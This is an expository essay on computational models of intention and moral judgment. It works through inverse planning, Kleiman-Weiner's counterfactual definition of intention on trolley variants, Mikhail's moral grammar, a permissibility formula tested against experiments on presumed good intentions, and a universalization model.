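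This is a good defence of inverse planning as psychology, but it also implies that observers will make systematic mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues mention one that matters for moral judgment. If someone wanted to help but planned badly, an observer who assumes good planning will conclude that she didn't care. The evidence also has a gap. Baker and colleagues started with 78 food-truck scenes but left five out of the analysis because the agent's behaviour in them was not consistent with rationality. Those scenes would have been the hardest test of people's assumption that agents are rational.

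The β rule allows only for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer. A chess beginner who looks only one move ahead repeatedly makes the same sort of mistake, so an expert with a low β is a poor model of that player. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published an algorithm that models the agent as planning part of the way ahead, acting, and then planning again. This lets an observer recognise the agent's goal even when its plan is failing.

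*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) builds this algorithm into a model of when people learn from others and when they find things out for themselves. The researchers set β and all the other quantities in advance and kept them the same in all four experiments, whereas Baker and colleagues could choose a new β for each experiment in 2009.

An observer who allows for poor planning must also infer how well the agent plans. A strange route may reflect a strange goal or poor planning towards an ordinary one. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this by choosing environments in which an agent's behaviour should reveal the most about its cognitive limits. According to the paper, learning only what an agent finds rewarding is generally not enough to recover those limits.

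### Cost of computation, open-ended goals and language

Inverse planning needs a great deal of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every combination of goal and belief. When the agent can't see everything, finding the best plan is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues reply that they are describing what people compute, not how they compute it. They suggest that people could take a shortcut in the food-truck scenes by first guessing the student's desires, assuming he had no particular expectations, and then using those desires to infer his beliefs. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The 2026 model of social learning reduces computation by discarding any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.1.

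An observer also needs a set of possible goals to choose from. Ana's observer had only a café and a library to consider, and the maze participants had three letters. Real goals can be as specific as "put the cups on the saucers, largest first, with the handles to the right". *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which is about robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, represents possible goals as short computer programs. A program can express the order of the steps and the exact placement of objects, so the researchers don't need to list the goals beforehand. Their planner can also make mistakes in choosing steps and in moving.

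Other researchers use language models for parts of inverse planning. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which mental states to include in the model of the agent, and revises that choice before doing the Bayesian calculation. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. Using language models makes inverse planning usable in situations that can't be written out as a maze, but it also makes the results harder to interpret as psychology. A good match with people's answers is evidence that people expect others to plan rationally if an explicit planner supplied the probabilities, but if a language model supplied them, we don't know which assumption about the agent the match supports.

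### Goals and beliefs without intentions

According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), observers infer things such as beliefs, preferences, rewards, costs, habits and intelligence from behaviour, and inverse planning models can recover them too. None of these shows which of the effects an agent foresaw were also intended.

An observer who sees the passer-by throw the switch in the trolley story can infer that she wants the five to live and expects the one man to be hit. Both inferences hold in the side-track and loop versions, but hitting the man is a side effect on the side track and her means of saving the five on the loop. Allowing for stops along the way, as in the maze experiments, doesn't help much. An alien's detour in a maze is evidence that it meant to make a stop, but the passer-by throws the same switch in both stories, so she makes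 no detour that would show she needed the man to be hit.

The drawbacks a person accepts don't show what she intended either. The woman who drives to the supermarket must mind the exhaust less than going without food, but she would make the same trip whether she minded it a little, didn't care about it or rather liked it. Even if we knew that she liked it, we wouldn't know whether she drove in order to produce it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a counterfactual test to separate the intended outcomes of an inferred plan from those merely foreseen.

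## How can a model tell intended outcomes from foreseen ones?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a counterfactual test to tell whether the passer-by at the switch intended an outcome. They remove the outcome from her decision problem and check whether she would still choose the same plan. If she would, the outcome was a side effect; otherwise, she intended it.

The test does not use any notion of right and wrong, and Cushman and Young (2011) offer some support for this design. They found that whether an outcome is a means or a side effect also affects people's nonmoral judgments, and that it affects their moral judgments mainly through the intentions they attribute to the agent.

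### The definition

The decision problem takes the form of an *influence diagram*, a causal graph with three kinds of node. State nodes stand for facts about the world, such as which track the trolley takes and whether it hits the one man. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, here whether to throw the switch. Utility nodes stand for how much the agent values what happens. A *policy*, written σ, picks an option for every decision node, and an *outcome*, written ζ (zeta), is a complete list of the values of all the nodes. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

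σ* = the policy σ with the largest total of P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ) over all outcomes ζ

U(ζ) is the sum of the utility nodes. P(ζ | σ), the probability of the outcome under that policy, is the product of the probabilities of the state nodes, each given the nodes that feed into it. Departing from a default, such as leaving the switch alone, carries a small penalty, and some of the model's verdicts depend on that penalty.

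If chance plays a part, the same policy can lead to several outcomes. The model keeps only one, the *best foreseen outcome*:

F = the outcome ζ with the largest U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*)

An *intention* is then a set of nodes, together with their values, that meets three conditions:

1. Every node in the set has the value it has in F.
2. If we remove the set from the diagram, the agent's best policy is no longer σ*.
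3. No smaller part of the set would do the same.

The last condition excludes side effects from the intention. If we removed both the danger to the five and the one man's death from the side-track diagram, the passer-by would change her plan. But she would also change it if we removed only the danger to the five, so the man's death isn't part of her intention.

The definition uses sets because people often have more than one sufficient reason for what they do. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Louis wants both of them dead, and would plant the bomb even if it could kill only one of them. He would change his plan only if the bomb could kill neither, so under the definition he intends both deaths.

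### Three tracks

We assume the passer-by's utility rises by 1 for each person who lives and falls by 1 for each death and by 0.05 for each throw of a switch. In the side-track case, throwing the switch gives her a utility of 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95, and leaving it gives her 1 − 5 = −4. We remove an outcome by having her plan as though it couldn't happen.

| What we remove | Side track: throw | Side track: leave | Loop: throw | Loop: leave |
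|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.95 | −4 | 3.95 | −4 |
| The danger to the five | 3.95 | 6 | 3.95 | 6 |
| The one man's death | 5.95 | −4 | 5.95 | −4 |
| The trolley hitting the one man | 5.95 | −4 | −4.05 | −4 |

On both tracks, she would not throw the switch if the five were in no danger, so she intends to save them. On the side track, she would throw it whether or not the trolley could hit or kill the one man, so hitting him and killing him are both side effects.

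On the loop, she would also throw the switch if the man were sure to survive. But if the trolley couldn't hit him, it would run round the loop and kill the five anyway. Throwing the switch would then achieve nothing, and the penalty of 0.05 for throwing it would be enough to stop her. She therefore intends the trolley to hit the man, but she doesn't intend to kill him.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised a third layout, the *side-side track*, to show that intentions can concern later steps of a plan. The trolley is heading for one man on the main track. A first switch would send it towards five people on a side track, and a second would send it from there onto an empty branch. Throwing only the first switch is worth 1 − 5 − 0.05 = −4.05, which is worse than throwing neither, worth 5 − 1 = 4. Throwing both is best, at 6 − 0.10 = 5.90.

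An observer who assumes that the passer-by values lives can therefore tell from the first throw that she means to make the second. According to the model, she also intends to save everyone on the tracks. If the one man were in no danger, she would throw neither switch (6 against 5.90), and if the five were in no danger, she would throw only the first (5.95 against 5.90). It is a little odd that she intends to save five people whom only her own plan endangers, but that intention explains why she throws the second switch.

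### How much of Bratman's account the model captures

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted to capture five features of intention taken from Bratman. Intentions are partial plans that connect means with ends, include the effects the agent expects, and leave out side effects. They also concern the future and give reasons for acting that are used in further reasoning, including moral judgment.

The set of nodes the model picks out has all five features in some form. It can include both later actions and states of the world. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) connects these with a distinction from planning research between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. The passer-by on the side-side track intends *to* throw the second switch and intends *that* everyone live. The model also meets Bratman's requirement that a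 person's intentions fit into one plan, since a single policy can't contain incompatible actions.

Commitment is harder to find in the model. For Bratman, a person who has settled on a plan doesn't keep reconsidering it. The model calculates the best policy at one moment, and nothing in the definition makes the agent stick to it when a slightly better one appears. Kleiman-Weiner suggests that an agent could use its intention to avoid constant replanning. It would carry on as long as events went to plan, and otherwise look for a way back to the intended state. This is sensible, but the definition doesn't require it. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built lasting commitment into a logical definition in 1990. Halpern thinks this is partly why their definition is so complicated, and notes that it can't represent utilities or counterfactuals.

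### When the observer doesn't know what the agent wants

So far we have assumed that the passer-by values everyone's life equally. An observer can't be sure of this, and has to infer her desires, the norms she follows and her intention together:

P(intention, desires, norms | action) = P(action | intention) × P(intention | desires, norms) × P(desires, norms) / P(action)

P(action) is difficult to calculate, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use *rejection sampling*. They repeatedly draw an imaginary agent's desires and norms at random from the prior, work out its best policy and intention, and keep the agent only if it would have done what the observer saw. The probability of an intention is the proportion of the remaining agents that have it.

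In their prior, the agent has a 0.1 probability of wanting everyone dead. Otherwise, for each track independently, the agent has a 0.05 probability of wanting the people on it dead. Of 4,000 imaginary passers-by, 400 want everyone dead. Of the other 3,600, another 9 (0.05 × 0.05 × 3,600) happen to want the people on both tracks dead. The table shows who would throw the switch if nobody made mistakes.

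| What the passer-by wants | Number | Throws to save five and kill one? | Throws to save one and kill five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 3,249 | Yes | No |
| Main track to live, side track to die | 171 | Yes | Yes |
| Main track to die, side track to live | 171 | No | No |
| Everyone to die | 409 | No | Yes |

When the switch saves five people and kills one, 3,420 passers-by throw it, and 171 of them want the one man dead. Like Louis, these 171 would throw the switch for his death alone or for the rescue alone, so they intend both. The probability that a passer-by who throws the switch intends harm is therefore 171/3,420 = 0.05. Before she acted, the probability that she wanted the man dead was 580/4,000 = 0.145. Throwing the switch lowers this probability because someone who wanted everyone dead would have let the trolley kill the five.

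When the switch saves one person and kills five, only 580 throw it. All of them want the five dead, so the probability of intended harm is 1.

That certainty disappears once agents can misjudge what they value. The full model multiplies the value of each track by random exponential noise. If the noise has the same distribution for both tracks, and we ignore the small penalty for using the switch, a passer-by who values every life will still save one and kill five a sixth of the time. The probability that the harm was intended then falls from 1 to about 0.49. In the five-for-one case, it rises from 0.05 to about 0.08. So how readily an observer calls someone who does harm a killer depends heavily on how often the observer expects decent people to make bad choices.

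The figure of 0.05 also depends on the prior's separate probability of malice towards each track, which has little support in the data. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues dropped it and raised the probability of wanting everyone dead to 0.15, the model's correlation with people's answers fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Without noise, that version assigns zero probability to someone who saves five by killing one having intended the death.

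Norms matter when one of the people is the agent's brother. The prior gives a 0.55 probability that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case the brother counts as 30 strangers. Otherwise he counts as one. If the brother is alone on the main track, five strangers are on the side track and we again leave out the noise, the probability that an agent who throws the switch intended to kill the five is 0.17. It would be 1 if a stranger were in the brother's place, but here the agent may have wanted to save him. The probability that the agent follows the loved-ones norm rises from 0.55 to 0.88.

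The brother can also make an agent look worse. If he is alone on the side track and the agent kills him to save five strangers, the agent may value all lives equally or may have wanted him dead. The probability that the agent intended harm is 0.21, about four times the probability when the person killed is a stranger.

An agent's attitude to risk can have the same effect as a norm. Kleiman-Weiner showed 198 people side-side tracks with one man on the main track, two or five people on the side track, and a second switch with a 0, 40, 90 or 100% chance of being broken. With five people and a 40% chance, throwing both switches leads to two deaths on average, while doing nothing leads to one. Someone who throws the first switch could be malicious, but could also be gambling on saving everyone with the second. Participants judged people who threw the first switch to be more willing to take risks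 than people who didn't. When they thought an agent hadn't meant to kill anyone, they also thought he had planned to throw the second switch. In the model, an observer also infers the agent's attitude to risk, and the model's predictions for this study correlated with participants' average answers at 0.96.

### One outcome, and all-or-nothing reasons

These results depend on the assumption that the agent aims at a single outcome. Suppose a doctor operates on a patient who will otherwise die, and the operation has a 30% chance of success. If the model selected the most likely outcome, it would imply that the doctor intends the patient's death. Weighting each outcome's probability by its utility avoids this. If a cure is worth 10 and death 0, the cure scores 3 and death scores 0, so the model selects the cure as the intended outcome.

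It still seems too strong to say that a doctor *intends* to cure a patient who will probably die, or that a lottery player intends to win the jackpot. Kleiman-Weiner would rather say that they hope to. He adds that someone may hope for any of several good outcomes, such as a smaller prize. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object to a later definition on similar grounds, since an agent may act for the sake of an outcome that isn't the best possible one.

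The formula also fails when every outcome is bad. Suppose the best available policy leads to a loss of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 5 with probability 0.1. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability gives −0.9 and −0.5, so the "best foreseen outcome" is the loss of 5, which is both worse and less likely.

Bratman's example of a man playing two video games shows the problem with a single outcome. He aims at both targets but can hit only one, so the best foreseen outcome has him hitting one, say the first, and missing the second. If we remove the first target, he will play only the second game, so he intends to hit the first. But if we remove the second target, he will play only the first game. This also changes his policy, so the definition, taken literally, implies that he intends to *miss* the second target.

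A model can also test whether an outcome matters by fixing it instead of removing it. Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 account allows this, and Halpern fixes the outcome at the value it would have had if the agent had acted. On the loop track, this means that the trolley hits the man and stops no matter what the passer-by does, so she has no need to throw the switch. Removal gives the same verdict for the opposite reason, since she wouldn't throw the switch if the trolley couldn't hit the man.

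Neither test deals well with reasons that matter only to a degree. Suppose a man takes a job whose pay is worth 10 to him and whose effort is worth -5, and he enjoys knowing that it will annoy his brother. If the annoyance is worth 4 to him, it is a side effect, because he would take the job without it and wouldn't take the job for that alone. If it is worth 6, either reason would be enough, and he intends to annoy his brother. A small change in how much he enjoys the annoyance therefore turns a side effect into an intended outcome. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that some aspects of intention may require changing how much an outcome is worth instead of removing it, but they don't develop the idea.

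The result can also depend on which alternatives the agent had. In another of Halpern's examples, the philanthropist Daniel values schools and clinics equally. He can support five schools and four clinics, support two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Either programme costs him 1 in overhead, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. Without the schools, he would switch to the second programme (4 against 3), but without the clinics he would still choose the first. This implies that he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which is clearly wrong. Halpern solves this by comparing the chosen action only with selected alternatives, in this case doing nothing. Daniel then intends both, but somebody has to decide which alternatives to use.

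### Does the passer-by on the loop track intend to kill?

Most readers will resist the verdict that the passer-by on the loop track intends to hit a man with a trolley but not to kill him. This is the problem of closeness again, and it also arises outside influence diagrams. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, considers a simple account on which an agent intends the expected consequences that explain why the agent acts, and notes that Bratman's view is similar. He points out that, on this account, even someone who pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley intends to stop it with the man's body, but not to harm him.

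This description of the plan has considerable merit. Knowing people's intentions is useful partly because it lets us predict what they will do next. If the man on the loop stopped the trolley and survived, someone who intended his death would have a reason to kill him, but the passer-by would presumably call an ambulance.

The loop can also still differ morally from the side track under this verdict. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people approve less of throwing the switch on the loop because it involves an intention to harm, and hitting someone with a trolley is surely harm. Mikhail's version of double effect, which Fitzpatrick quotes, covers battery as well as homicide.

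This defence works only if the diagram divides events finely enough, but not too finely. "The trolley hits the man" could become two nodes, one for his body stopping the trolley and one for his injuries. The passer-by needs only the first, so she would no longer intend any harm. Halpern shows that if a single node instead stands for both the impact and the death, she intends to kill. He thinks this is the right diagram for someone who can't imagine the man being hit without dying.

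That suggestion is reasonable, but to test it we would need to know how the agent, or the person judging her, divides up events. The same difficulty arises outside moral cases. Halpern describes a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. She wants both, and either would be enough to make her study. With one node for the grades and one for the job, his definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, because securing the grades also secures the job. If we add a node for her sense of accomplishment at the grades, the definition implies that she intends both.

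Another possibility is to replace the question of whether she intends the harm. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether an agent deliberately involves people in something to benefit from their involvement, and harms them in the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the harm itself need not be useful to the agent. Quinn's principle therefore distinguishes the passer-by on the loop, who uses the man in this way, from the one on the side track, who doesn't, even if we treat the impact and the death as separate outcomes. Fitzpatrick argues that a psychological version of the principle fits people's moral judgments better than versions that depend on intended harm. The counterfactual test could still be part of such a theory, because it identifies whose involvement the plan needs.

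It is less clear what ordinary people think the passer-by intends. Kleiman-Weiner cites a 2008 study by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others in which people judged the agent more responsible, and the act more intentional, on the loop than on the side track. Those results don't show whether people would separate the hitting from the killing. The 2015 experiment doesn't either, because all of its stories used the side-track layout.

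## How do inferred intentions shape judgments of permissibility?

Most people would turn a runaway trolley onto one man to save five, but would not throw a man in front of it to save the same five. Many can't explain the difference. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, quotes a participant who called the reaction "intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable".

Mikhail thinks that people judge such cases by rules they can't state, which he calls a *moral grammar*. English speakers can tell that "the dog the man bit it" is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and he believes moral judgment works in much the same way. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007) contrasts accounts of this kind, which treat moral judgment as intuitive, with the view that people reach moral judgments by conscious reasoning. Mikhail also holds that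 the moral grammar is innate, as many linguists believe the grammar of language is, but his analysis of particular cases doesn't depend on this.

### Acts as trees

On Mikhail's account, an observer breaks an act into steps and arranges them as a tree. The trunk runs from what the agent physically does, through each further means, to the end the agent is pursuing, and side effects branch off it. The table shows how Mikhail sorts the steps in the side-track case and in the *footbridge* case, where the agent throws a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

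| Part of the tree | Side track | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| End | Keeping the trolley from killing the five | Keeping the trolley from killing the five |
| Means | Throwing the switch, turning the trolley | Touching the man (battery), throwing him (battery), causing the trolley to hit him (battery) |
| Side effects | The trolley hits the one man (battery), he dies (homicide) | The man dies (homicide) |

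*Battery* is a legal term for harmful or offensive contact without the person's consent. The man's death is a side effect in both trees, so it can't explain why people judge the cases differently. The difference is that the footbridge tree has three batteries on the trunk and the side-track tree has none.

The observer then applies rules to the tree. One prohibits battery as a means. Another, a version of double effect, allows harm as a side effect if the good effects outweigh the bad ones, no alternative is morally better, and the act isn't wrong in itself (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018, *Presumed Innocent*). These rules make the problem of closeness much less pressing, because the observer can condemn the footbridge agent without showing that he intended the man to die. Lawyers sort effects in a similar way, and Mikhail's examples range from the laws of war to the taxation of charitable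 gifts.

In an early test on 40 people, Mikhail and two colleagues found a very large difference between the switch and the footbridge (χ² = 29.0). With 20 people per case, 19 accepting throwing the switch and 2 accepting throwing the man would give that figure. But the footbridge agent also touches his victim, which could affect judgments for reasons other than intention. The loop track is a better comparison with the switch because the agent's movements stay the same while the trolley's hitting the man moves from a branch to the trunk.

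The grammar sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, but doesn't predict how many people will accept each one. It also starts from a tree whose parts already have labels such as "end" and "side effect", whereas a trolley story usually gives only causes and effects. The passer-by may have thrown the switch to save the five, with the one man's death as a side effect. But if she threw it because she wanted him dead, his death would be her end and the rescue would be a side effect. The same facts fit both trees, so the observer has to choose between them.

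### A formula for permissibility

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues deal with both problems by working with probabilities. The model in the previous section gives the probability that an agent intended harm, which we can call H. They turn H into one score and the number of lives into another, and take a weighted average:

intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − H)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

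permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The result is the probability that someone will call the act permissible. The intention score is 0.89 when H is 0 (harm was certainly not intended), 0.5 when H is 0.3, and almost 0 when H is 1. Even a modest suspicion that harm was intended therefore lowers the score steeply. The lives score is 0.5 when the act saves as many people as it kills.

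If we leave out the noise in the agent's choices, H is 0.05 for someone who kills one person to save five, and 1 for someone who kills five to save one. This gives:

- Five saved, one killed: 0.8 × 0.852 + 0.2 × 0.769 = 0.84
- One saved, five killed: 0.8 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 0.231 = 0.05

With the noise, which makes H about 0.08 and 0.49, the results are roughly 0.8 and 0.2.

The intention score accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. Reversing the numbers changes the lives score's contribution to the result by only 0.11. The deaths of the five count against the agent mainly because they make it look as if he wanted to kill.

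### Strangers and brothers

In the 2015 experiment, 100 participants read about a man called Hank who throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. At least one track always held a single person, which gave 11 combinations. Participants judged whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he acted in order to kill, and whether he acted in order *not* to kill the people on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought he believed all lives should count equally or only those of loved ones.

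Participants found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They approved less if the person killed was Hank's brother. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that participants considered it highly impermissible to kill two strangers to save one, but permissible to kill two strangers to save a brother. A formula that only counts lives can't explain this difference, because two people die and one is saved in both cases. In the model, the difference arises because Hank may have acted to save his brother. The slider answers fit this explanation, since participants thought Hank put loved ones first when he saved his brother, and were surer of it the more strangers he killed.

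Alternatively, people may think that a man is allowed to put his brother first, whatever they conclude about whether he wanted to kill the strangers. The formula can't represent such a permission, because the loved-ones norm can affect the result only through H. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The overall correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had the data when they set the parameters and did not then predict new answers. The simpler version of the model from the previous section, which also left out the weight of 0.8, did almost as well, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much weight people give to intentions compared with lives. The effects of the two are hard to separate in the stories about strangers, because an agent who kills more people than he saves also looks more likely to have wanted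 someone dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also did not test the formula's numbers on the other two layouts. On the loop track, the agent certainly intends the trolley to hit the man. If that counts as intending harm, the formula gives 0.16, compared with 0.84 on the side track. They checked only that the loop comes out as less permissible, as Mikhail had found. For the side-side track, they relied on their own judgment that throwing the first switch is permissible if the agent plans to throw the second.

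### The presumption of good intentions

Levine and colleagues varied intentions separately from the number of deaths, which helps show how much intentions matter. Their main aim was to test Mikhail's suggestion that observers fill in missing intentions with a "presumption of innocence": if an act has a good effect and a bad one, they assume that the agent intended the good one unless something indicates otherwise.

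In the first experiment, throwing the switch saved five people and killed one. Some participants read nothing about Hank's aim, some read that he wanted to save the five, and some read that he wanted to kill the one. All then said whether it was permissible for Hank to throw the switch and chose whether his reason was to save or to kill. In the second experiment, throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. After exclusions, the first experiment had 169 adults and the second had 165. The last column of the table gives the 2015 formula's result without noise, with H set to 0 or 1 where the story states Hank's aim.

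| Saved / killed | Stated aim | Said he acted to save | Said it was permissible | 2015 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1 | None | 98% | 72% | 84% |
| 5 / 1 | To save | 98% | 78% | 87% |
| 5 / 1 | To kill | 33% | 49% | 16% |
| 1 / 5 | None | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 / 5 | To save | 98% | 35% | 76% |
| 1 / 5 | To kill | 18% | 18% | 5% |

Participants who were not told Hank's aim answered almost exactly like those who were told that he wanted to save people. Levine and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis that both groups attribute the same intention predicted the data about 15 times better in the first experiment, and about 8 times better in the second, than the hypothesis that one group's answers do not help predict the other's.

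The first experiment couldn't show that people presume good will, because saving five people by killing one is already evidence of it. In the second, Hank killed five people and saved one, which suggests malice, yet 95% of participants still said that he was trying to save the one man.

That figure probably overstates how charitable people are. Participants had to choose one of two reasons, so they couldn't say that Hank wanted both, and a person who thought there was a 40% chance that he meant to kill would still choose "to save". In the 2015 experiment, which asked about saving and killing separately, people were more ready to say that Hank acted in order to kill when the switch killed at least as many as it saved. But for every combination of numbers killed and saved, they attributed the aim of saving more often than the aim of killing.

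The formula fits the permissibility answers less well. Nearly all participants who read that Hank wanted to save the one man accepted this, but only 35% thought he was allowed to kill five people to do so. The formula predicts 76% because it treats what a well-meaning agent does as mostly permissible. When Hank saves five people because he wants to kill the sixth, the formula's prediction is too low, at 16% compared with the 49% of participants who found this permissible.

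In the formula, changing Hank's aim from saving to killing lowers permissibility by 71 percentage points, and reversing the numbers lowers it by 11. Changing his aim shifted participants' judgments by 29 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second, while reversing the numbers shifted them by 43 points if his aim was good and 32 if it was bad. Some participants didn't believe that Hank wanted to kill, which weakens the apparent effect of his aim. If we assume they judged him as if he had meant well, the effect in the first experiment rises to about 43 points, still well short of 71.

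People therefore seem to object to the five deaths directly, whether or not they suspect Hank of wanting them. The formula could allow for this by giving intentions less weight. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, it gives 82%, 46%, 50% and 14% for the four rows with a stated aim, much closer to what participants said. It isn't clear whether the formula would then still predict judgments of the stories about Hank's brother, where the number of lives does little to predict them.

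### Three-year-olds and the squirrel

Levine and colleagues also tested 133 children, aged three to six, with a gentler story. A squirrel is about to eat five children's cookies. Sally puts up a gate that keeps the squirrel from those cookies but sends it to another child, whose cookie it eats.

| Stated aim | Said she did not make the one child sad on purpose | Said she should have done it |
|---|---|---|
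| None | 66% | 60% |
| To save the five cookies | 60% | 72% |
| To have the one cookie eaten | 14% | 22% |

Again, the children who weren't told Sally's aim answered much like those who heard that it was good. The presumption of a good aim seems weaker than in adults, but the question was different. The children were asked about "on purpose", which concerns intentional action, and a child might say that Sally made the one child sad on purpose because she knew it would happen. Many said this even after hearing that she only wanted to save the five cookies. The finding is stronger evidence that children don't assume a bad aim than that they assume a good one.

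The researchers leave open whether people are born with this presumption or learn it because most of the acts they see are presumably well meant. They note that most of the children came from fairly stable, peaceful homes in one New Jersey county, and that children who see more deliberate harm might expect more of it.

Other studies have found what looks like the opposite tendency. When it isn't clear whether an agent was involved, infants and adults are quicker to infer one from a bad outcome than from a good one. The two findings are compatible. A bad outcome may make us suspect that somebody caused it, and once we know who it was and see a good effect as well, we may assume that they were aiming for the good effect.

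### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

In Mikhail's grammar and the 2015 formula, intentions help determine whether people find an act permissible. Philosophers disagree about whether intentions should affect these judgments. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) compares tactical bombing with a terrorist campaign that kills the same number of noncombatants. He thinks the moral difference between them only appears to lie in what the two sides are aiming at. In his view, intentions do not directly affect whether an act is permissible, but they do affect what he calls its *meaning*, including how other people may appropriately blame the agent for it.

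In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, Gibbard gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. We think badly of the tyrant, but he did what he ought to have done. The same seems true of Hank. If his wish to kill the one man made throwing the switch impermissible, he would have to let five people die because of his bad motive, which is very hard to believe. If Hank asked beforehand whether he could permissibly throw the switch, he would need to know who is on the tracks, and it would be odd to tell him to examine his feelings about the one man first.

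Wołk objects that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of double effect, on which permissibility depends only on the agent's intention and not on whether the good outweighs the harm. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the 2015 formula. If intentions have no direct bearing on permissibility, giving them any weight is a mistake, whether that weight is 0.4 or 1.

A better reply is that Hank's hatred and the loop track raise different issues. His hatred is a fact about him, and another passer-by could throw the same switch without it. On the loop, anyone who throws the switch to save the five has to use the one man's body, and can see this from the layout of the tracks. Someone could agree with Scanlon about the tyrant and still think it's wrong to use a person this way.

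Ordinary people only partly separate permissibility from intention. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Scanlon's point that one can do the right thing for the wrong reasons, and some of Levine's participants evidently agreed. Of the 55 who read that Hank wanted to kill the one man, 27 called the act permissible and 18 said he was really trying to save the five. So at least 9 accepted that he meant to kill and still thought he was allowed to throw the switch.

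But Hank's stated aim clearly made a difference in the first experiment, so at least some people did not keep the two apart. The difference was smaller and statistically uncertain when he killed five to save one, perhaps because few people approved of that anyway. In Cushman's study, whether the agent wanted the harm explained more of the variation in judgments of permissibility than in judgments of blame, although on Scanlon's view it should matter mainly for blame.

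Scanlon could accept all this, since he is making a claim about ethics and people may be confused. He could also say that some participants answered "not permissible" because the survey gave them no other way to condemn Hank. Researchers could test this by asking, for example, whether a bystander who knows what Hank wants should stop him from throwing the switch. Anyone who thinks Hank's motive makes the act impermissible should be at least tempted to say yes, even though five people would then die.

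## What besides intention decides whether people find an act permissible?

Every trolley story puts someone's life at stake, but people also condemn acts that hurt nobody. Many feel it is wrong not to vote, for example, even though one vote almost certainly makes no difference to a national election and few people stay at home out of malice. The 2015 formula can't explain this judgment, because it uses only the probability of intended harm and the number of lives saved and lost.

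### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People who disapprove of not voting often say, "Imagine if everybody did that!" Taken literally, this would also make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, therefore propose that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to do the act. Most people don't want to be dentists, so that freedom does no harm. The researchers call this way of judging *universalization*, and model it as follows:

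P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + b))

U(0) is how well things go for the group if nobody does the act, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who want to do it do so. τ (tau) is how much the difference between the two matters to the person judging, and b is a general leaning towards disapproval. Suppose τ is 3 and b is −1. If the group would lose nothing, the probability that the person finds the act acceptable is 0.73. If it would lose 1 point, the probability is 0.12.

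Testing this required an act that is harmless when one person does it but disastrous when many do. In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. The fish will be fine if fewer than three people use it, but will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In another, they would all like to catch more but hold back because they worry about the fish. John has the same aim in both versions, and his hook does no damage in either.

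The table shows how many participants found John's act acceptable in this experiment and two others.

| Story | Harmless if everyone felt free to do it | Harmful if everyone felt free to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Others don't want the hook / do want it | 76% | 44% |
| Fish can't die out / can die out | 93% | 51% |
| Others don't want a new motor oil / do want it | 71% | 42% |

In the first experiment, participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. The second experiment addressed this by having everyone else want the hook but keep to traditional methods out of personal commitment. Only the danger to the fish varied. In the third, John runs a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, so participants who objected were probably thinking of the fishermen.

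Fairness could also explain these results. When the others want the hook and the fish can die out, John can use the hook safely only because the others don't use it, and people may think he is taking advantage of them. Levine and colleagues did not include fairness among the rival models. When they asked a separate group why John's act was wrong, 86% accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, but 56% accepted the explanation that it was unfair.

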